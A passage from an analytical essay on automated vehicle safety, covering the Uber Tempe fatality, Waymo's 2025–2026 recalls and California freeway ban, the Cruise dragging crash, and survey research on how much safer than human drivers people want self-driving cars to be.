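Following distance involves a similar trade-off. If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 30 mph, an ADS that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard can avoid hitting it from about 7 metres behind. From two seconds behind, or about 27 metres, the ADS can stop in time by braking at less than 3 metres per second squared. The longer gap lets the ADS brake more gently, which gives the driver behind more time to react and so protects the ADS from a rear-end crash that would be someone else's fault. An ADS that used its quick reactions to follow more closely would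 lose much of their safety benefit, just as racing drivers seem to lose much of the safety benefit of their skill.

An ADS also has to be assertive enough to make progress. Suppose it is waiting to turn left across oncoming cars that arrive at random, one every six seconds on average. The average wait for a gap of at least *t* seconds is (*e*^(*qt*) − 1) ÷ *q* − *t*, where *q* is the number of cars per second. An ADS that accepts a gap of six seconds waits about four seconds on average, while one that requires eight seconds waits about nine. A longer wait is usually harmless, but a car that starts to turn and then slows or stops may surprise the driver behind it or block the oncoming lane.

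Braking at every possible danger is also risky. Suppose a car meets a real emergency every 50,000 miles, but its software wrongly detects one every 1,000 miles. If the car always brakes hard, it will make 50 needless emergency stops for each necessary one, and each needless stop risks a rear-end collision. Waiting for confirmation would avoid many of these stops but delay the necessary one. One compromise is to brake gently while the software checks, as the fuzzy safety model in Regulation 157 does when a gap starts to become uncomfortably small. Uber chose to have its test cars wait without braking at all.

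### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car travelling at about 45 mph hit and killed her. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an employee in the driver's seat supervised. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the ADS did:

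| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the ADS classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The ADS classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It changed her back to "other", noticed that she was partly in its lane and planned to steer round her |
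| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still or moving along another lane.

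Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried about false alarms. During the delay, the ADS would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator that the delay had begun. If the ADS still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

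A rough calculation from NTSB's timeline shows how much stopping distance the system lost. At first detection, the car was about 110 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped with gentle braking of less than 2 metres per second squared. When the delay began, it was only about 22 metres away, and stopping would have taken nearly all the car's braking force. Braking from there at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared would still have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, if the brakes had reached that rate at once.

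The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these tests itself and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

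Uber relied on the operator as its main safeguard. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and did not look up until about one second before it. In a test at the site four nights later, a police officer driving slowly could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, a distance the Uber would have covered in almost ten seconds. That officer knew to look for someone, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

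The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the ADS driving. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

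Visual Expert criticises the emphasis on the operator, arguing that supervising a reliable machine is a different task from driving and one that people do badly. That is a strong argument against a safety plan that depends on constant human vigilance. It is a weaker excuse for this operator, who chose to watch a show. But Uber should have expected some operators to do this and could have monitored them.

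IIHS used the crash to illustrate errors in perception, prediction and execution, while PAVE called it an outlier. The crash involved an experimental system, so it is weak evidence of how often current robotaxis fail. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking available.

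### Inattention in supervised cars

Drivers using Level 2 assistance have much the same job as Uber's operator, usually without her three weeks of training. More reliable software can make their supervision less effective. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 90% of them, leaving one uncaught mistake every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the software five times more reliable, so that it makes a mistake only every 50,000 miles. If the driver now trusts it too much and catches only 40%, the car becomes more dangerous than before, with one uncaught mistake about every 83,000 miles.

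Drivers seem to relax as they gain experience with driver assistance. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2020) describes research by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which cameras recorded drivers showing more signs of disengagement once they were comfortable with the technology. IIHS's *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do* adds that people use these systems on roads they weren't designed for, and calls such risks foreseeable.

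The evidence on crashes is weaker. IIHS looked for safety benefits from partial automation in data on Nissans from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Its president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation was a convenience feature, like heated seats, "rather than a safety technology". But The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving* points out that the data did not show which systems were switched on when each car crashed. The cars are also old, so the findings may not apply to newer models with cameras that check where the driver is looking. NHTSA's crash reports can't settle the question either, because they don't include mileage.

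Driver assistance also leaves the choice of speed to the driver. In another IIHS study, people driving by hand averaged 6.1 mph over the limit, while those using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, averaged 7.0 mph over. CleanTechnica's *IIHS Dishonestly Using Speed Limits To Bash ADAS* (2021), a hostile commentary on that study, stresses how small the difference is. Still, the cars were holding an illegal speed because their drivers had set it, which is the kind of choice PAVE said no ADS developer would offer.

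## What do automated vehicles get wrong that attentive people rarely do?

Driverless cars have entered freeway lanes closed for construction, passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater and misread police officers directing traffic. Often the sensors had detected what mattered, but the software responded wrongly. Few of these incidents hurt anyone, though in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and seriously injured her. Waymo updated its software to fix the work zone and school bus problems, but both recurred. People also pass stopped school buses and drive into floods, but probably for different reasons.

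Most of the evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers write and send to NHTSA, so the causes below are largely Waymo's own explanations. Waymo appears often because it does most of the driverless driving, not necessarily because its cars are worse than other companies'.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By May 2026, its cars had driven into closed ramps or lanes 13 times. The table below draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the spring and summer, and on Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) for the autumn.

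| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
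| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo updated the software in all 3,871 affected cars, and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents, apparently including one on 5 November in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame | |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November |
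| 19 November | | Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, covering all 4,488 of its cars |

Waymo said that in the spring incidents its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes put avoiding another hazard ahead of staying out of the zone. For example, if a lorry is merging from the left and there is a gap between the cones on the right, software that penalises getting close to the lorry much more than crossing a line of cones will steer the car through the cones. An attentive person would probably brake instead, knowing that people may be working on foot beyond the cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, recalled in The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" where the lanes merged, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

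The June update addressed both causes. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked those zones above other freeway hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed how it plans for scheduled closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return of freeway service to late July, perhaps because the cars returned to freeways before they carried passengers there again.

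Despite all this, the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn, though the update may have helped. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was larger in the autumn, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. If its cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half, but an outsider can't check this without the mileage.

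Newer equipment did not remove the problem. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, because no other version could drive on freeways without a person. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* expected the new sixth-generation vans to be unaffected, but the November recall includes both generations. Waymo does not yet have a software remedy for that recall and is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

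Driving fast in a closed lane is dangerous even when the lane looks empty. A car travelling at 65 mph needs about 67 metres to stop if it begins braking after half a second and slows by 8 metres per second every second. If a worker steps out from behind a parked lorry 30 metres ahead, the car will still be doing about 55 mph when it reaches her. At 25 mph, it would stop in less than 15 metres.

### Police directing traffic

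On 6 November, police on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a "traffic break", in which patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to hold back traffic so crews ahead can clear debris or a crash. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

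In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering his first traffic break after moving to California. He was confused, but he guessed that an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing did not want anyone to pass, so he stayed behind. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. His claim that any other driver would have done the same goes beyond his evidence, since some people do try to get around police, but an attentive driver who wants to obey can usually work out what to do.

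Waymo filed a separate recall in November over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

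If the car moved off because it could no longer see the officer, the problem was partly memory. A person who has just seen an officer's raised palm does not forget it when a bus passes between them. Uber's software failed in a similar way when it lost track of Elaine Herzberg's earlier movements.

Remembering the last signal would not be enough, because if the officer has left and the traffic lights are working again, a car that keeps waiting will block the junction. A person would check whether the cross traffic was still moving and what nearby drivers were doing. Waymo finished installing its update on 6 November, before it filed the recall, so there has been little time to see whether the fix works.

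### Stopped school buses

Drivers who stop for a school bus generally have to wait until its driver turns off the red lights and folds back the stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the automated driving system predicts what other road users will do.

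Waymo programs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including school buses. This rule had not caused the problem before the update, but afterwards the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. An attentive person would realise that the driver of a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph at a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November they had installed new software in every affected car. The new software prioritises waiting for the bus over clearing the way. In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

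By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that one happened on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update and the day before its Safety Board decided on the recall. Officials in Texas had asked the company to stop operating at certain times, and Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether it had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and declined the officials' request.

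The NTSB is investigating several later incidents in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026 and one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. In November, NHTSA opened its query into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

So the update may have removed the fault Waymo identified, but it did not solve the wider problem. In its earlier investigation, NHTSA asked about cars that pass a bus as it prepares to load or unload, while children are getting on or off, as the bus finishes, or at any other time the arm is out. A car could fail in each situation for a different reason. For example, software that no longer tries to clear the way for a stopped bus might still react too late when an arm begins to extend. NHTSA has not yet announced what caused the later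 incidents.

The law makes drivers wait for a stopped school bus because a child may step out from in front of it, where nobody can see her. Waymo said in its recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* also quotes its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, citing the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries. The cars probably would brake for most children they could see, but even at 10 mph, a car that takes half a second to begin braking covers 2.2 metres before it slows. Claims Journal reported when the query opened that in one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

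### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. InsideEVs reports that the car was stranded in deep water.

On a fast road, slowing without stopping is often sensible because a stationary car risks being hit from behind and most standing water is shallow. But it is a poor response to water that could carry the car away.

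Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 cars. In May, NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing a final remedy and would have to describe it in an amended report. The interim measure makes a car less likely to encounter a dangerous flooded road, but it does not correct what the car does if it reaches one because the forecast or the map is wrong.

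Driving into floodwater is the failure that people most obviously share with automated vehicles. More than half of flood drownings in the United States happen after someone drives into floodwater. Many of those drivers presumably saw the water but misjudged its depth, or decided to risk it to get home. A robotaxi has no such reason to press on, so careful design should be able to prevent this error.

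### The Cruise crash of 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her as well, and came to a stop. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over to avoid blocking traffic. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph before stopping again.

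The car's mistake was moving after the initial impact, which an attentive person would have been unlikely to do. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Pulling over after a minor bump protects other traffic, but the software did so here without having located the pedestrian. The initial impact is not good evidence of bad automated driving, since many people would also have hit someone thrown in front of them.

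Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. It had little chance to show whether the change worked, because California had already suspended its permits to offer a driverless service and to test without a human driver, according to a California State Assembly document, and General Motors abandoned its robotaxi business the following year.

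That penalty was based on both the crash and California regulators' accusation that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. The company later admitted giving NHTSA a false report and paid a criminal fine. A person who hid part of what happened in a crash would also expect to be punished for hiding it, so the case is weaker evidence than it first appears that automated vehicles are held to a higher driving standard.

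### Why one fix is rarely enough

In several of these failures, the software followed a rule that usually makes sense, such as keeping out of a bus's way or clearing the road after a bump, in a situation where it was dangerous. An investigator would probably call the same mistake by a person a decision error. The Phoenix cars that drove past ramp-closure signs made something closer to a recognition error, but inattention does not explain this failure or the others. Better sensors would help cars detect signs they cannot see now, but would do much less to stop them from misinterpreting signals.

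The incidents also tend to come in groups, because if one robotaxi misreads a closure, others running the same software may well misread it too. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure near Burlingame, which is easier to explain by a shared fault than by three unrelated lapses.

Shared software also makes faults faster to fix. Waymo installed its June update across the affected fleet in two weeks, and no authority could correct the habits of thousands of human drivers that quickly. But an update can also introduce a fault across the fleet, as the school-bus case shows. A person who has stopped properly for school buses for years is unlikely to suddenly start driving around them.

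Engineers usually start a fix from the incidents they know about. Suppose that 20 different arrangements of cones, signs and traffic can mislead the software, all equally common. Thirteen random incidents would involve about ten of them, so fixing those ten would prevent roughly half of future incidents. Waymo's 13 incidents happened on only three dates. If each date involved just one kind of arrangement, a fix limited to those three would prevent only about 15%. Waymo's broader changes to recognition and speed suggest that it tried to generalise beyond the known incidents, but the autumn incidents show that it did not generalise far enough.

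People need fewer of these fixes because they know why a lane is closed. Someone who knows there are workers on the road can apply the same reasoning to cones, a parked lorry with a flashing arrow or an officer waving a torch. Hogan expects companies to program their cars to handle such situations one recall at a time. That may work, but it exposes other people to each new mistake before engineers know it exists.

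### How often people do the same

Many human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses. In 2019, the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services asked bus drivers in 39 states to count illegal passes on a single day. About 131,000 bus drivers counted 95,319, or roughly seven for every ten buses. The association's more recent surveys, scaled up to the whole country, suggest a total of around 40 million a year.

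Passing a stopped school bus is therefore an error that people make too. Presumably some of the people in the surveys never noticed the bus, some did not know the law and others were in a hurry. Some of Waymo's cars stopped correctly and then drove on while the stop arm was still out, which seems unusual, although the surveys do not count people who did that separately.

A rate would be more useful than a total. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 40 million illegal passes would be about 12 per million miles. Waymo's rate in Austin, where it had 19 documented violations, would be lower than that only if its cars drove more than about 1.6 million miles there over the same months.

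Even this comparison is rough. The national mileage includes night, holiday and freeway driving, which involves no stopped school buses, and the Austin count may miss some violations. The right denominator is the number of times a driver meets a stopped bus and has to wait. No such rate appears to have been published for both people and automated vehicles. Waymo could probably calculate its own, since its cars record what they meet. Its Safety Board considered how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the December 2025 recall, but the recall report gives no figures.

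Work zones are harder still to compare. American work zones have about 100,000 crashes and 900 deaths a year, and most of the people killed are drivers or passengers, not workers. But many of these crashes happen in open lanes, such as when someone hits the back of a queue. The national totals also leave out drivers who enter a closed lane and leave without hitting anything, as Waymo's cars did in the autumn incidents. Attentive people probably don't often drive between cones at freeway speed, but nobody seems to have measured this.

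### The freeway ban as a test

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from all driverless operation on the state's freeways but still allowed it to carry passengers on other roads. The department concluded that the freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. It gave particular weight to the fact that this continued after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. It also cited the traffic break on Interstate 280.

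Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 were largely isolated and had involved no injuries or collisions. But it stopped its driverless freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It had also restricted freeway driving in April and May after its own safety committee reviewed the incidents. Its staff evidently agreed that driving can be dangerous enough to justify stopping a service even if nobody gets hurt.

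Waymo's fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but that figure excludes freeways. When the fleet lost access to freeways, the DMV was therefore not overriding a proven record of driving safely past road crews at 65 mph. This makes the loss a less clear case of a higher standard than it first appears, even though millions of worse drivers kept their access.

Waymo's cars had 24 known closed-lane incidents in 2026 with no reported injuries, but this is limited evidence that such incidents are low-risk. If each had a one-in-eight chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 4% chance of no injuries in all 24. The data therefore rule out only fairly high risks, and may not rule out even a one-in-eight risk, because several incidents happened on the same day and are not independent.

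How strict the ban seems depends partly on who counts as the driver. In California, a person who collects four penalty points within 12 months can lose their licence, and an ordinary moving violation usually adds one. If the software is a single driver, 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days could easily justify a suspension, so a ban only from freeways is lenient. If each car is a separate driver, the ban seems harsh, because at most a small fraction of the fleet did anything wrong and the ban covers every car.

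Treating the software as one driver makes more sense for predicting future behaviour, because a car that has not yet met a confusing closure may well respond like one that has. But that driver covers far more miles than any person. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year and collects four points has one recorded violation every 3,000 miles. If Waymo's fleet had driven a million freeway miles during those 40 days, it would have had one closed-lane incident every 91,000 miles. Even that comparison would be inconclusive, because the person may have committed hundreds of other offences that police never caught.

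Human drivers may not drive through a closed work zone either, but Waymo faced stricter enforcement, based on detailed records that ordinary drivers do not produce. The DMV acted because it expected the cars to enter closed work zones again, which was reasonable after a fix had failed to stop similar incidents within five months. A narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off freeways at night or near known closures, might have protected workers with less disruption to passengers, although Waymo had already tried to steer its cars away from planned closures and some still drove in.

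To regain freeway access, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions. The DMV has set no date for a decision. Until then, Waymo can keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo still had no software fix on 30 November, and there was no sign in early December that California had lifted the restriction.

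## Why do people ask more of machines, and should they?

In surveys, most people want an automated car to be several times safer than the average human driver before they will accept it. They also want human drivers to be better than average, so only part of this demand is specific to machines. It is reasonable to ask a company for more evidence than a learner driver, because one fault can affect a whole fleet. Once an ADS is clearly safer than people, both for its passengers and for everyone around it, keeping it off the road is harder to justify.

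### How much safer?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. They randomly assigned each person to consider either human driving or self-driving, and described a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Each person rated every risk on a four-point scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risks that the same share of each group would accept. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

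Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea and found an average ratio of 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries. For injuries, the Chinese ratio was only 2.4. They also compared the answers with the actual number of road deaths:

| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 85 | 188 |
| Half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
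| Half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Human drivers in both countries are far less safe than what people call acceptable. Half of the Chinese respondents wanted self-driving cars to be hundreds of times safer than current traffic, but half also wanted human drivers to be about 90 times safer. People travel by car anyway, presumably because they need to, so these answers are poor evidence of what they would refuse to use. Many people also find such small probabilities hard to judge, and the interviewers approached respondents in places such as parks and shopping malls.

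In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues told 120 Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. The participants rated its risk about as acceptable as another group rated that of an average human taxi driver, although the self-driving taxi still frightened them more. The researchers did not test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, so a smaller safety advantage might have been enough.

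Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which makes them five to six times as safe by that measure. So for injuries they seem to meet the ratios these surveys imply, but their record is too short to show whether they do for deaths.

### Drivers who rate themselves highly

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. The researchers also asked how much safer than average a ride-hailing car would have to be for respondents to take it, with half the sample answering about a self-driving car and half about a human driver.

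Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted a safer car. When the human driver and the self-driving car were both 75% or both 90% safer than average, more people would accept the human driver.

Bonnefon points out in The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that a car slightly better than the average driver would make sense only to people who believe they are average or worse, and very few do. But people who rate themselves above average can be right. Suppose that 100 drivers have 100 crashes between them, an average of one each, and that 20 reckless drivers have 60 of those crashes. The other 80 drivers have 40 crashes, or half a crash each. If one of them switched to a car 10% safer than the average driver, her expected number of crashes would rise from 0.5 to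 0.9.

Percentiles are a better test of overconfidence, because only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver. In a second survey, of 896 Americans, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, so many respondents must have been wrong. Their answers about self-driving cars are less clear, because the question gave examples of cars that were 10% or 50% safer than the average human, but respondents had to answer with a percentile.

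Shariff and colleagues then tested whether correcting this overconfidence would make people less demanding. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants rated their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of automated cars.

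Across the whole study, participants wanted a human driver safer than 68% of drivers and an automated car safer than 79%. They wanted a better driver than the median in both cases, so only the 11-point difference reflects a stricter demand on machines. The death in Tempe, nine weeks before the study took place in May 2018, may have widened that gap.

Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most American drivers in an online sample wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be. They wanted this before riding in one, buying one, or allowing them on public roads. Self-interest does not explain the last demand very well. A very safe driver has good reason to keep driving herself, but she would benefit if a drunk driver in the next lane switched to an automated car that was only as safe as the average driver.

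People may also react more strongly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. That choice makes sense only if the harm is at least 100 times as bad as being unprotected. Companies that promise safety may face a similar reaction when their cars kill someone.

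### Who gets the blame?

Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One was the main driver, and the other was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame or had caused the death, on a scale up to 100.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the other failing to step in, participants gave the person about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two studies. The size of this gap is uncertain, because it was only 2.6 points in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants. The presence of a person seems to have reduced the blame for the machine. In the second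 study, the machine received 75.6 points when it drove alone and 59.5 when it had a human backup.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) warned in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, that juries might be too easy on the makers of cars with shared control, and suggested that federal rules might be needed instead. The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this concern. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that Uber settled and faced no criminal charge, while its operator received supervised probation after a plea deal. They describe such a person as a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system's failures, although this operator was not blameless.

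A robotaxi has no human driver to share the blame. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people stories about crashes caused by a single driver, then ran a second study with 317 people. Overall, participants blamed machines more than people for the same mistakes, though the differences were small and the second study was inconclusive for simple situations. Participants thought a machine was slightly more likely than a person to make a mistake, so unusually high expectations of its ability do not seem to explain the extra blame.

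Participants blamed both human and automated drivers most for mistakes in simple situations. This may help explain why people react so strongly when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, a mistake most drivers would consider easy to avoid.

If these results hold outside experiments, the public will judge robotaxis more harshly than human drivers but may be too lenient about faults in driver assistance. That would be unfortunate, because the evidence that partial automation prevents crashes is much weaker than the evidence that Waymo's driverless cars do.

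### What British participants wanted

The British government commissioned research on what its proposed standard meant to the public. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) is based on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place to discuss crash statistics, automated vehicles and imagined situations.

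The share of those surveyed who thought a careful and competent driver was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Most participants rejected the average driver as too low a standard. The sample was small and not representative, so these figures do not show what the British public thinks.

The workshops may also have influenced the answers. The researchers showed participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average, and support grew once people understood the term this way. They recommend explaining the benchmark as equal to "the standard of the very best drivers". But British law requires even learners to drive carefully and competently, so participants may have endorsed a higher standard than the government has proposed.

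Participants disagreed about how many people already meet the standard of a careful and competent driver. One suggested the top 5% of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers did. When they considered imagined crashes, they rarely accepted any excuse and usually thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash, a test that many people who consider themselves careful would fail.

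Participants also cared about who provided the evidence. When asked which kind of information they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or an audit, 16 chose real-world crash figures and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They distrusted information directly from manufacturers. Some expected to want less proof once automated vehicles became familiar, and compared them with aircraft, which passengers now trust without asking for data. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) says the government will use the findings to develop its safety principles.

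### The cost of waiting

Demanding more safety can lead to more deaths if people keep driving when they would otherwise have used a safer machine. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared policies that would allow automated vehicles once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Shariff and colleagues report that Kalra and Groves estimated the 10% policy would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect safety. Liu and colleagues report that the difference exceeded half a million lives in some scenarios.

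The 10% improvement explains only a small part of this. At the 2025 death toll, cutting American road deaths by 10% would save about 110,000 lives over 30 years, even assuming automated cars did all the driving from the first day. The larger estimates depend on the cars improving. Kalra and Groves expected early deployment to provide more real-world data, which would help developers reach a 90% improvement sooner.

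Automated cars can prevent deaths only if people use them. Shariff and colleagues raise the possibility that crashes by early models will cause a backlash that delays safer ones. Suppose automated cars did 20% of American driving. They would prevent about 730 deaths a year if they were 10% safer than average, and about 6,600 if they were 90% safer. A one-year delay in the safer cars would cancel about nine years of benefit from the early ones. Neither Shariff and colleagues nor Kalra and Groves could know how the public would react to real deployments.

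A regulator would also struggle to tell when a fleet's death rate was 10% below the current American average. By the statistical method used for the IIHS crash rates, the fleet would have to drive roughly 35 billion miles before the difference became clear. That is about 130 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

Koopman and Widen point out another problem with comparing automated cars and average drivers. Suppose an automated fleet has 10% fewer deaths, but only because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. If the same cars would be safer with a person driving, automation has made them less safe. Regulators could then save more lives by putting emergency braking in ordinary cars.

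Waymo's record differs from this example, since its cars also had far fewer insurance claims than recent human-driven models. On city streets, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is already much closer to 90% than to 10%. At current rates, average human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars. Keeping such a fleet off those streets would therefore lead to more injuries, and some of the people hurt may be people who would not ride in it.

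### What a lower average can hide

Koopman and Widen accept that automated vehicles should pose less risk overall than human drivers, but they do not think this is enough. One of their reasons is that a faulty update, a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network could cause hundreds of cars to fail at once.

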